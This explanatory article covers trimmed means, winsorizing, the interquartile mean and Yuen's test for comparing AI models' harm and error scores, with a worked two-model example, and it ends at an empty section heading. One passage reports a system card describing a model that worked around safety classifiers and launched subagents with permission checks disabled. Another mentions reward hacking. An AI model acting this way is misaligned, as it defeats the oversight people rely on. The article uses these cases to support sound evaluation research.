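# Trimmed means and tail-sensitive measures for comparing the harm and error scores of AI models

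## How a few severe outputs can dominate a model's average score

An evaluation of an AI language model usually runs the model on a set of prompts and scores each output. A severity score measures how harmful or wrong an output is, with higher scores meaning worse outputs. Evaluators commonly compare two models by their average severity scores, so a few very high scores can decide the comparison regardless of the rest. A trimmed mean removes a set number or share of the lowest and highest scores and averages what is left. It describes ordinary behaviour and varies little from one test to the next. A tail-sensitive measure, such as the average of the worst 5% of scores, describes the worst behaviour and varies much more. The choice between them matters in a safety evaluation, where the worst behaviour may be the whole reason for testing.

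### From outputs to scores

Severity scores come from several sources. A classifier, meaning a model trained to recognise a category such as abusive text, outputs a probability between 0 and 1. Human raters grade outputs against a rubric. On a task with a numerical answer, the error itself can serve as the score, such as the gap between a predicted and an actual price. For open-ended text, the score often comes from an LLM judge, a language model that reads and rates the output. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, a judge rates each compliant answer from 0 to 25 on each of completeness, ease of implementation, accessibility of the resources needed and novelty beyond public sources. The four ratings add up to a severity score of at most 100.

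*FUSE* separates the severity of compliant answers from expected harm. The two can rank models differently, since a model that rarely complies may give very harmful answers when it does. Each measure estimates a different property of the whole distribution, called its target quantity, and evaluators often don't state which one they are estimating. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates for the wider universe need wider error bars, so some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not beyond it. The calculations below estimate performance on the wider universe.

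### Ten outputs out of a thousand

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 prompts and a judge scores every answer from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. Model A gets 500 scores of 0, 490 of 2 and 10 of 100. Model B gets 400 of 0 and 600 of 2. The mean score is 1.98 for A and 1.20 for B. A's ten scores of 100 contribute 1,000 of its 1,980 points, slightly over half. The 95% quantile, the value at or below which 95% of the scores lie, is 2 for both models. Apart from those ten outputs, A looks better than B because it has more zeros.

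How much should anyone trust the gap of 0.78? The standard error is the typical distance between a sample estimate and the true value over repeated samples. For a mean, the usual estimate is the standard deviation *s* of the scores divided by √*n*. That gives 0.313 for A and 0.031 for B, and the ten severe outputs account for 98% of the squared deviations behind A's figure. Welch's comparison, the ordinary test for two means with unequal variances, divides the gap by the combined standard error:

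$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}} = \frac{0.78}{0.315} \approx 2.5$$

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval runs from 0.16 to 1.40, which excludes zero, so A is significantly worse by the usual convention.

Now vary only the number of severe outputs, and give every other affected output a score of 2.

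| Severe outputs from A | A's mean | Difference from B | Standard error | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.044 | −4.5 | −0.29 to −0.11 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.29 | 0.225 | 1.3 | −0.15 to 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.315 | 2.5 | 0.16 to 1.40 |
| 15 | 2.47 | 1.27 | 0.383 | 3.3 | 0.52 to 2.02 |

Each severe output adds about 0.1 to A's mean. A's mean is lower than B's with two severe outputs and higher with three, and the difference reaches conventional significance at eight. If A's true rate of severe outputs is 1%, the count in a sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 3, and roughly one test in seven would produce five or fewer severe outputs, or fifteen or more. Two laboratories could therefore test the same two models and, without either making a mistake, publish different conclusions, one that A is clearly worse and the other that there is no clear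 difference.

In the row with no severe outputs, B is worse, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence against A in the original data. Both findings can be true because B is worse in the bulk of its outputs and A is worse in the tail, and the mean combines these two differences into one number.

### Why the normal approximation is slow

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the theorem's standard form. For N independent draws from any distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ², the distribution of √N(μ̂ − μ), where μ̂ is the sample mean, approaches a normal distribution with variance σ² as N grows. The theorem does not specify how large N must be for the approximation to be good.

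When scores are lopsided, it can take many of them before their average is close to normally distributed. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a symmetric distribution, is about 9.7 for model A's scores. Averaging *n* scores divides the skewness by √*n*, which still leaves 0.31 at 1,000 prompts. The Berry–Esseen theorem gives an upper bound on the error in any probability read off the normal curve. For model A, the bound is about 0.15 at 1,000 prompts, and bringing it under 0.01 takes more than 200,000 prompts. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error is smaller.

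By direct calculation, if A's observed proportions were the true ones, the nominal 95% interval for its mean would cover the true mean in about 93% of samples. The interval would lie wholly below the true mean in almost 7% of samples and wholly above it in under 1%. A sample that happens to contain few severe outputs has both a low mean and a small standard error, so its interval is too low and too narrow. Such intervals understate the model's harm, which is the worse direction to err in a safety test.

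Rarer failures may not appear in a test at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases where the model worked around safety classifiers, or launched subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, and the standard error calculated from that sample would not reflect the behaviour.

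The central limit theorem does not apply when the variance is infinite. For example, if the chance that an error score exceeds *x* falls off like *x*^−1.5 for large *x*, the scores have a finite mean but infinite variance. The sample standard deviation then tends to keep growing as data accumulate. The sample mean approaches the true mean at the rate *n*^−1/3 instead of *n*^−1/2, so halving the gap between them takes eight times as much data instead of four. More prompts still improve the estimate, but the usual error bar no longer has its stated coverage.

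### Advice on error bars

Much of the present practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen super-population. It recommends reporting a standard error with every mean, and a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way. Miller considered the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing a statistic on many resamples of the data, unnecessary for simple averages because the central limit theorem covers any scores with finite variance when there are many questions. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommended analysing the question-by-question differences, because shared difficulty cancels out. This is good advice in general, but it does little for the running example because nearly all the noise comes from A's ten outputs. Even a perfect correlation between the two models'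 scores would only reduce the standard error from 0.315 to about 0.28.

Bowyer and colleagues objected to the "large number of questions" part. They simulated right-or-wrong benchmarks with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. They recommend the Wilson score interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval, and they decline to name a sample size above which the central limit theorem is safe to use. These intervals are meant for yes-or-no scores, so they don't apply directly to a 0–100 scale, but they can be used for the share of severe outputs. Model A had ten severe outputs in a thousand, which gives a Wilson interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

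In the newest guidance on graded scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated samples of 15 to 100 items from a wide range of distributions, including some that were strongly skewed and some with 70% zeros. On continuous scores between 0 and 1, the ordinary *t* interval covered the true mean 91% of the time on average, but only 38% of the time in the worst scenario. The plain bootstrap performed almost the same. A *t* interval with a logit transformation, which keeps the limits within the scale and allows them to be asymmetric around the mean, averaged 95% coverage and never fell below 90%. One such interval for model A runs from 1.45 to 2.70, while the ordinary one runs from 1.37 to 2.59. The higher upper limit is useful because when the ordinary interval misses, it tends to fall below the true mean.

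Arawjo also warns against running any test on raw judge scores. In simulations with 1-to-5 ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when common measures of agreement between judge and humans were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers routinely cite as reassuring. The proposed fix is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a random subset of human-labelled outputs and corrects the comparison for it. Severe scores need checking against human labels more than most scores do, because a single one can shift the mean considerably.

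Official advice is more basic. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was a draft open for comment until March 2026. According to Executive Gov, it asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors instead of treating scores as absolute. Even that would improve on common practice, since Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. But a better confidence interval still describes the mean, and none of these repairs will help if the mean is the wrong quantity to estimate.

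### Three kinds of scale that people call heavy-tailed

Strictly, a distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, so that a few of them can dominate a sum. Writers on AI evaluation use the term for at least three situations, each with different mathematics.

The textbook case is an error score with no upper limit. If a model estimates costs or quantities and is scored by the size of its error, one answer can be wrong by a factor of a million. The variance of these scores may be infinite, and no amount of data can confirm that it is finite.

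On a bounded scale with rare high scores, such as the one in the running example, the variance is always finite, and on a scale from 0 to 100 it cannot exceed 2,500. The central limit theorem therefore applies to independent scores, but the distribution of their average may approach a normal distribution slowly. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 factual queries on a scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. The paper calls the results heavy-tailed only in the working sense that they decay more slowly than an exponential on that grid, because such a scale cannot support claims about a true infinite tail. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate of 0.586, so an error count does not distinguish them. In Wang's fitted tails, however, each extra point of severity cuts the number of errors about 4.5-fold for DeepSeek-V3.2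 and about 13-fold for Ministral-14B. The scores are less reliable than the fits suggest. Three human raters agreed well on a sample of 519 items, but agreement between the LLM judges was only moderate, and merging the scale into five levels left almost nothing of the original ranking of models by tail slope.

A few severe outputs do not always dominate a model's average. *IatroBench* (2026) measured the harm that models do by leaving out clinical information. Llama 4 Maverick had a mean omission harm of 2.28 and a median of 2, with 98% of its scores at 2 or above. DeepSeek V3.2 had a mean of 0.85 and a median of 1. The means are close to the medians, so a few extreme answers are not driving the averages, and the two models differ in their ordinary behaviour. It is easier to check whether a few outputs dominate when evaluators keep the whole distribution, as *HarmProfile* (2026) does with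 more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models.

A logarithm can also turn a bounded score into a practically unbounded one. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three LLM judges assess eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. They combined the assessments into a harm score *h* between 0 and 1 on each of four dimensions, then summed −log(1 − *h* + 10⁻⁶) across the dimensions. On this scale, a move from 0.98 to 0.99 adds as much as a move from 0.50 to 0.75. If every rating on a dimension were nine out of ten, its log-risk would be about 2.2; if every rating were ten, it would be 13.8. That ceiling is set entirely by the 10⁻⁶, which is included to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With 10⁻³ instead, the ceiling would be 6.9. The transformation keeps the order of scores on a single dimension, but it changes the means, and part of the tail results from the analyst's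 choices.

The same data show how much a real average can depend on a few prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average risk in the study, and the figures that Abhishek and colleagues report imply that the worst 5% of its prompts, about 45 of them, supply about 53% of its total log-risk. The worst 5% of prompts on bias supply about 93% of its total bias score, which is the bounded *h* for that dimension before the −log(1 − *h* + 10⁻⁶) transformation. For Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest average risk, the worst 5% supply about 19% of total log-risk and 14% of the total bias score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three judges, so its absolute scores call for some caution. Still, the pattern makes sense, because as a model's ordinary outputs approach zero harm, what remains of its average has to come from the few harmful ones.

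## What a trimmed mean estimates

A trimmed mean limits how far a few such prompts can move an average. Sort the *n* scores of one model from the lowest, *X*₍₁₎, to the highest, *X*₍ₙ₎, remove *k* from each end and average the rest:

$$\bar{X}_k = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} X_{(i)}$$

With *k* = 0, the trimmed mean is the ordinary mean. With *k* as large as possible, only the middle one or two scores remain, and the result is the median. Evaluators usually choose a trimming fraction τ and set *k* to τ*n*, rounded down.

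In the running example, trimming 5% from each end means *k* = 50. For model A, this removes 50 zeros, all ten scores of 100 and 40 twos, and the remaining 450 zeros and 450 twos average 1.00. For model B, it removes 50 zeros and 50 twos, and the remaining 350 zeros and 550 twos average 1.22. Model A therefore has the lower trimmed mean, although it had the higher mean, 1.98 against 1.20. Removing eight scores, less than 1% of the sample, from each end is enough to reverse the order.

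To say what the 1.00 estimates, we need the quantile function *Q*(*u*), the score at or below which a share *u* of all the model's outputs would lie. The ordinary mean is the average of *Q* over every *u* from 0 to 1. The target quantity of the trimmed mean is the average over the middle part only:

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-2\tau}\int_{\tau}^{1-\tau} Q(u)\,du$$

The sample formula differs slightly from this one when τ*n* is not a whole number, but the difference vanishes in large samples (Nagy, 2025, *Robust Statistical Methods*). The quantiles between τ and 1 − τ are always finite, so the target exists even when an error score's tail is too heavy for the score to have a mean.

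### Symmetric and skewed scores

Trimming a symmetric distribution equally at both ends leaves it symmetric about the same centre. UW-Madison's *Lecture 12* (2019) proves this by showing that the deviations above and below the centre cancel. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median therefore all estimate the same number, and the choice between them depends only on which is most precise.

The modern case for trimming comes from this setting. Around 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed that a small share of extreme observations can make the mean a poor estimate of the centre. In Nagy's example, most observations come from one normal distribution and a few come from another with the same centre and five times the spread. The median is more precise than the mean once the second group makes up about 2.6% of the data. Stephen Stigler later tested eleven estimators on historical measurements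 of physical constants whose true values are now known, such as the speed of light. In 1977 he recommended the 10% trimmed mean, the lightest trimming in the comparison.

Stigler also proved in 1973 that the trimmed mean is approximately normal in large samples only if the quantile function has no jump at the trimming points. Model A's quantile function jumps from 2 to 100 at *u* = 0.99. Trimming exactly 1% would therefore be a bad choice, because it would remove every severe output from a sample with ten of them but leave three in a sample with thirteen. Trimming 5% puts the cutoff well away from the jump.

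Harm scores are rarely symmetric, and in skewed data the mean, trimmed mean and median can estimate very different values. *Robust Statistical Methods Using WRS2* (Mair and Wilcox, 2020) gives an example using 19 times, in seconds, for which people kept an apparatus in contact with a target. The mean is 448, the 10% trimmed mean 343 and the median 262. With 19 values, 10% trimming removes only the lowest and the highest, which is 2,611 seconds.

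More data would not close a gap like this. If model A's observed proportions were its true ones, its 5% trimmed mean would settle at 1.00 and its ordinary mean at 1.98. The trimmed mean is the average harm of the middle 90% of A's outputs, so an evaluator who reports it as the average for all of them understates A's average harm by about half. Trimming can also raise an average. B's scores lean slightly the other way, with more twos than zeros, so its average rises from 1.20 to 1.22 after trimming.

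### Winsorizing, capping and deleting

Winsorizing, named after the biostatistician Charles Winsor, keeps every output but replaces each score that trimming would remove with the nearest score that trimming would keep. The winsorized mean is the average of all the scores after this replacement. In the data from Mair and Wilcox, it is 380, between the trimmed mean and the ordinary mean. Winsorized scores are also used to calculate the standard error of a trimmed mean.

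Capping replaces every score above a fixed limit with that limit. The evaluator chooses the limit in points, whereas in winsorizing the limit comes from the data. Deleting suspected outliers by eye differs from all of these methods because the analyst decides how many scores to delete after looking at the data, and may delete more from one model than from another. Mair and Wilcox describe two estimators that identify and remove outliers automatically.

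| Treatment of the scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 25% trimmed mean | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5% winsorized mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Mean after capping at 10 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Mean after capping at 50 | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| Mean after deleting A's ten highest scores | 0.99 | 1.20 |

A looks better with a cap below 22 and B looks better with a cap above 22, so the comparison depends on the choice of cap. The median has a different weakness on a scale with few distinct values. A's median is 1.00 only because it is the midpoint between a 0 and a 2. No output received that score, and one more output with a score of 0 would lower the median to 0.

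### How much one output can matter

The influence function describes how an estimator responds when a very small share of outputs with score *x* joins the distribution. For the ordinary mean it is *x* minus the mean, which grows without limit as *x* grows. For the trimmed mean, Nagy derives

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\frac{1}{1-2\tau}\begin{cases}Q(\tau)-W & x\le Q(\tau)\\ x-W & Q(\tau)<x<Q(1-\tau)\\ Q(1-\tau)-W & x\ge Q(1-\tau)\end{cases}$$

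where *W* is the winsorized mean. The function is a straight line between the trimming points and constant beyond them.

A score outside the trimming points still influences the trimmed mean, even though the estimator discards it, because the number of discarded scores is fixed. When a new score of 100 enters model A's top 50, a score of 2 leaves that group and is included in the average again. The new score therefore has exactly the same effect as an additional score of 2. It raises A's trimmed mean by about 0.001, whereas it would raise the ordinary mean by about 0.098.

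A different rule, which Peter Huber studied in 1964, gives extreme scores zero influence by ignoring any score more than a set distance from the centre. UW-Madison calls this rule "a type of trimmed sample mean", which adds to the confusion. The true winsorized mean has a different influence function from both. Nagy shows that this function jumps at the trimming points, because winsorizing puts extra weight on the two scores at those points.

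The breakdown point, unlike the influence function, concerns large changes rather than very small ones. It is the smallest share of contamination, meaning scores that do not come from the distribution under study, that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. It is zero for the ordinary mean of an unbounded score, since one score can be large enough to move the mean any distance. It is one half for the median, and Nagy proves that it equals τ for the trimmed mean.

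The proof does not depend on where the extreme scores come from, so the trimmed mean limits the effect of accurate scores for terrible outputs as well as that of a judge's mistakes. Up to a share τ of a model's outputs can be arbitrarily severe without moving the estimate beyond a fixed limit. Suppose forty more of A's answers had scored 100 instead of 2. Its mean would rise from 1.98 to 5.90, but its 5% trimmed mean would stay at 1.00. The next severe answer, the fifty-first, would be the first to change the trimmed mean, raising it by about 0.11.

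If severe outputs replace *k* of the original ones, the trimmed mean cannot exceed a fixed limit, which is the average of the original scores without the lowest 2*k*. For B with *k* = 50, this limit is 1.33, while the same replacement could raise B's ordinary mean to 6.20.

An estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 cannot move arbitrarily far, so Nagy redefines breakdown for bounded scales as the share of contamination that moves the estimate to the edge of the scale. Oddly, this definition would make the ordinary mean of harm scores more robust than the 5% trimmed mean, because the ordinary mean reaches 100 only if every output scores 100, while the trimmed mean reaches it when 95% of them do. The largest shift that a given share of severe outputs can cause, as in the calculation for B, is a better guide to robustness.

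### Trimming only the top

Two-sided trimming makes sense for quantities that can have extreme values in both directions, such as signed forecasting errors. A severity score cannot fall below zero, so there are no extreme low scores to trim. Trimming only the top 5% gives a mean of 0.95 for A and 1.16 for B.

These figures are lower than the two-sided ones, 1.00 and 1.22, but the ratio between the models is the same. More than 5% of each model's scores are zero, so trimming the bottom 5% removes only zeros and leaves the sum unchanged. The divisor falls from 950 to 900 for each model, which raises both averages by the same factor. One-sided and two-sided trimming therefore rank two models the same way whenever both have enough zeros to fill the bottom trim.

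Trimming both ends and trimming only the top can give different results when few scores are zero. In *IatroBench*, 98% of Llama 4 Maverick's omission scores were 2 or above, so trimming 5% from the bottom would remove every answer that scored better than 2. Trimming only the top would keep those answers, but the quantity it estimates is never above the ordinary mean, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the figure needs a label that makes this clear.

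### The interquartile mean

The trimmed mean most common in AI research, the interquartile mean (IQM), removes half of the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for benchmarks in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The IQM is the 25% trimmed mean of the scores from all training runs on all tasks, which means it drops the highest and lowest quarters. Higher scores are better in this field, so the failures are in the lowest quarter.

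The outliers that the interquartile mean (IQM) was meant to exclude were mostly whole games. On Atari benchmarks, researchers rescale each score so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*, which dominated their averages over 55 games. Many researchers reported the median across games instead, but a median would stay the same even if the scores on nearly half of the games were zero. The median is also imprecise. In simulations with one algorithm, reliably detecting a 25% improvement with the median took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100, at a time when most papers used three to ten runs. Detecting these improvements with the IQM took fewer runs than with the median.

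The confidence intervals come from a stratified bootstrap. It resamples the runs of each game separately, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the recomputed IQMs as the interval. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm and found good coverage with ten runs per game, but intervals that were too narrow with three. Because the procedure resamples runs and not games, the interval reflects how much the IQM would vary across new runs on the same games, but not how it would change on new games.

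The IQM is still a standard headline figure. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports an IQM of 0.96 for a new method and 0.84 for an earlier one on the 26 games of Atari 100k. It uses the IQM on the grounds that easy games such as *Breakout*, *Boxing* and *Krull* would inflate a mean. The IQM is now also used in language model evaluation. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can write fast low-level code, defines it with the integral formula, though its main tables report geometric means.

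Different definitions of the trimmed mean can give different results when scores are tied. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) averages every score between the first and third quartiles, inclusive. Model B's quartiles are 0 and 2, so this definition would keep all 1,000 scores and give 1.20, the ordinary mean. Removing 250 scores from each end gives 1.40.

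Recent criticism of the IQM concerns the bottom quarter of scores, which it discards. *SACHI* (2026) praises the IQM as robust to "catastrophic seeds", meaning training runs that fail badly because of an unlucky random start. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, object to the same property because their method is meant to prevent such failures. When they added it to an existing algorithm under intensive training, the mean rose from 1.02 to 1.24 and the IQM only from 0.97 to 1.13. They attribute the difference to rescued runs that the IQM discards. That is plausible, but some of the best scores rose too, and the mean includes the top quarter while the IQM does not. People stopped trusting the mean because a single task can dominate it. Another of their baselines averaged 5.28 over eleven tasks, and one task with a normalized score of about 50 contributed 4.6 of that.

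The choice of summary statistic can change a ranking. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods for exploring unfamiliar environments. One variant came second by IQM and fifth by median coverage, because it collapsed on some runs of the two hardest mazes and the IQM excluded those runs. Yang and colleagues regard this as a point in favour of the IQM, which reports typical performance. Someone who had to rely on the method in a hard maze would probably want a score that counts those runs.

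Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that the IQM removes entire tasks rather than statistical anomalies. On Atari 100k, the four agents they averaged scored 6.35 on *Boxing* and 0.014 on *Seaquest*. With gaps that large, the runs in the bottom quarter come mostly from the same few games every time, those where the agents play hardly better than at random. Their alternative splits the games into two halves, those where agents do well and those where they do badly, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which stays low if either average is low.

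Safety research also uses the IQM. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses agents that earn a high reward without doing what their designers wanted. The paper's supplementary comparison uses nine training runs per method, drops the two best and the two worst, and averages the middle five. A repair method that failed completely on two of its nine runs could therefore have the same IQM as one whose two worst runs were only slightly below the rest.

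## Testing the difference between two trimmed means

With 5% trimmed from each end, model A averages 1.00 and model B averages 1.22. We need the standard error to judge whether this gap of −0.22 could be sampling noise, but the usual formula does not work on trimmed data.

### Why an ordinary t-test fails on the kept scores

An ordinary t-test is unsuitable for the 900 scores that remain for each model after the 50 lowest and 50 highest are removed. The test assumes that the 900 scores are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but they are not independent, because whether a score is kept depends on all the other scores. The cut-off points also vary from sample to sample. A sample with unusually many high scores has a higher upper cut-off, which raises the trimmed mean, and the spread among the kept scores does not reflect this variation.

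The resulting error can be large. For normally distributed scores with 20% trimmed from each end, the ordinary formula gives a standard error only 56% as large as the true one. A test at the 5% level would then find a difference between two identical models about 27% of the time. With 5% trimming, the rate would be about 11%. In the running example the error is slight, with a standard error of 0.047 instead of 0.049, because hundreds of outputs share the scores at the cut-offs, 0 and 2, so the cut-offs hardly ever change.

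### The winsorized variance

The influence function leads to the correct standard error. In large samples, the gap between a trimmed mean and its target is approximately the average influence of all *n* scores, including the discarded ones. Let *X*ʷ be a score after winsorizing, so that anything below *Q*(τ) becomes *Q*(τ) and anything above *Q*(1 − τ) becomes *Q*(1 − τ). All three branches of the influence function then reduce to one expression:

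$$\bar{X}_k - T_\tau \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{IF}(X_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{X_i^{w}-W}{1-2\tau}$$

The terms of this sum are independent if the outputs are, and each has mean zero because *W* is the mean of *X*ʷ. The variance of their average is therefore the variance of one term divided by *n*. Writing σ_w² for the variance of *X*ʷ, and *s_w* for the standard deviation of the sample's winsorized scores, we get

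$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}_k)\approx\frac{\sigma_w^2}{(1-2\tau)^2\,n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar{X}_k)=\frac{s_w}{(1-2\tau)\sqrt{n}}$$

Winsorizing sets the discarded scores to the cut-off values, so they still contribute to the variance, but by a limited amount. For the 19 contact times described earlier, Mair and Wilcox report a standard error of 103 seconds for the 10% trimmed mean and 136 for the ordinary mean.

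Model A's winsorized scores are 500 zeros and 500 twos. Their variance is 1.00, compared with 98.1 for the original scores. Winsorizing changes none of B's scores, so their variance remains 0.96. The standard errors of the trimmed means are 0.035 for A and 0.034 for B.

### Yuen's test

In 1974 the statistician K. K. Yuen put trimmed means and winsorized variances into Welch's comparison. For each model *j*, let *h_j* = *n_j* − 2*k_j* be the number of scores left after trimming. The squared standard error is

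$$d_j=\frac{(n_j-1)\,s_{w,j}^2}{h_j(h_j-1)}$$

which is nearly the same as the formula above in large samples. The test statistic and its degrees of freedom are

$$t_Y=\frac{\bar{X}_{t,A}-\bar{X}_{t,B}}{\sqrt{d_A+d_B}},\qquad \nu=\frac{(d_A+d_B)^2}{\dfrac{d_A^2}{h_A-1}+\dfrac{d_B^2}{h_B-1}}$$

The evaluator compares *t_Y* with a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Without trimming, the procedure is exactly Welch's test.

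In the running example, *d_A* is 1,000/(900 × 899), or 0.001236, and *d_B* is 960/(900 × 899), or 0.001187. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, 0.049. The test statistic is −0.222/0.049, about −4.5, with about 1,797 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.32 to −0.13, so B's trimmed mean is significantly higher than A's.

Welch's test on the same 2,000 scores gave a statistic of +2.5, which made A significantly worse. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the true means were equal, is about 0.013. The p-value for Yuen's test is below one in 100,000. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests have different null hypotheses (the statements of no difference that they try to reject). Welch's null hypothesis is that the two ordinary means are equal, and Yuen's is that the two trimmed means are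 equal. Both are probably false here. Yuen's smaller p-value shows only that the evidence for a difference in ordinary behaviour is stronger than the evidence for a difference in average harm. It doesn't make Yuen's result the better basis for choosing a model.

The change from one answer to the other is abrupt:

| Trimmed from each end | A | B | Difference | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
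| None | 1.98 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.315 | 2.5 |
| 5 scores (0.5%) | 1.49 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.318 | 0.9 |
| 9 scores (0.9%) | 1.10 | 1.20 | −0.10 | 0.321 | −0.3 |
| 10 scores (1%) | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.045 | −4.5 |
| 50 scores (5%) | 1.00 | 1.22 | −0.22 | 0.049 | −4.5 |
| 200 scores (20%) | 1.00 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.074 | −4.5 |

As long as one score of 100 remains, winsorizing resets the discarded ones to 100, and the standard error stays as large as before. Trimming the tenth and last score of 100 cuts the standard error by a factor of seven. Further trimming increases the difference between the trimmed means and the standard error in the same proportion, so t stays at −4.5. An evaluator who tried several trimming fractions could therefore report a significant result in either direction, or none at all, which is a good reason to fix the fraction before seeing the scores.

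### Error rates and power in simulations

Simulations can estimate a test's false-positive rate and its power. The false-positive rate is the share of simulated comparisons with a true null hypothesis in which the test still finds a difference. Power is the share of comparisons with a real difference in which the test detects it. For a test at the 5% level, researchers often accept a false-positive rate between 2.5% and 7.5%.

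Mills (2014), in *The Effects of Differential Between-Group Skewness on Homoscedastic, Heteroscedastic Trimmed Mean*, simulated two groups with 60 or 100 scores in total, 5,000 times per condition. The conditions combined unequal group sizes, variance ratios up to 8 to 1, and skewness that differed between the groups in degree or direction. Welch's test had a false-positive rate of 10% to 11% when both groups were heavily skewed and the smaller one had the larger variance, and its rate reached 13% when the groups were skewed in opposite directions. The false-positive rate of Yuen's test stayed within the accepted range. Most AI evaluations have much larger samples, and Welch's test improves with more data, but model A's scores are more skewed than any distribution Mills used.

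Evaluations often compare more than two models, and Yuen's method extends to several groups. *Effect of non-normality on test statistics for one-way independent groups designs* (Cribbie, Fiksenbaum and colleagues, 2012) tested this extension with 20% trimming and an average of about 30 scores per group. With three groups, the worst false-positive rate was 12.9% for the untrimmed Welch test and 6.7% for the trimmed one. With eight groups, the worst rates were 28.6% and 9.2%, so trimming greatly reduced the problem but did not fully solve it. Trimming lowered the power, or how often the test detected a real difference, from 72% to 64% with three normal groups of equal variance, but raised it from 38% to 63% with three heavily skewed groups.

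Kellermann, Nguyen and colleagues, however, recommended against the trimmed test in *A Simulation Study of the Independent Means t-test, Satterthwaite's Approximate t-test*. They ran 100,000 simulations per condition, with total samples of 10 to 400 and variance ratios up to 20 to 1. For their most skewed distribution, Satterthwaite's test, which is nearly identical to Welch's, had an acceptable false-positive rate in 77% of conditions. Yuen's trimmed test had an acceptable rate in 28% of conditions with 5% trimming and 19% with 20% trimming. Across all distributions, the share of conditions in which Yuen's test with 5% trimming had an acceptable rate fell from 77% with 50 scores to 59% with 400.

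The studies probably disagree because they define "no difference" differently. Mills and Cribbie and colleagues made the true trimmed means equal when they tested the trimmed methods. Kellermann and colleagues appear to have made the ordinary means equal, and in skewed data with unequal variances the trimmed means then differ. In an exponential distribution, which has the same skewness as their most skewed case, the 20% trimmed mean lies 0.24 standard deviations below the mean. If two groups with this shape have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 4, their trimmed means differ by about 0.72. The null hypothesis of Yuen's test is false here, so the test should reject it more often as the sample grows. The warning still matters to anyone who reads a significant Yuen result as evidence about average harm, because two models can have the same average harm while the one with more variable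 scores has the lower trimmed mean.

Another option is a rank test, which replaces each score by its position in the combined sample and tests whether one model's outputs tend to rank higher. Keselman, Cribbie and Zumbo (1997), in *Specialized Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in the Two-Sample Problem*, compared rank tests with Yuen's test on groups of equal variance across seven distributions. With eight scores per group, average power was 51% for the standard rank test and 32% for Yuen's test with 20% trimming from each end. With 24 per group, the figures were 56% and 36%. In the running example, a rank test would also favour A. If one output is drawn at random from each model, B's is worse 30% of the time and A's 21%. This comparison gives a score of 100 no more weight than it would give a score of 3.

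### Bootstrap and permutation versions

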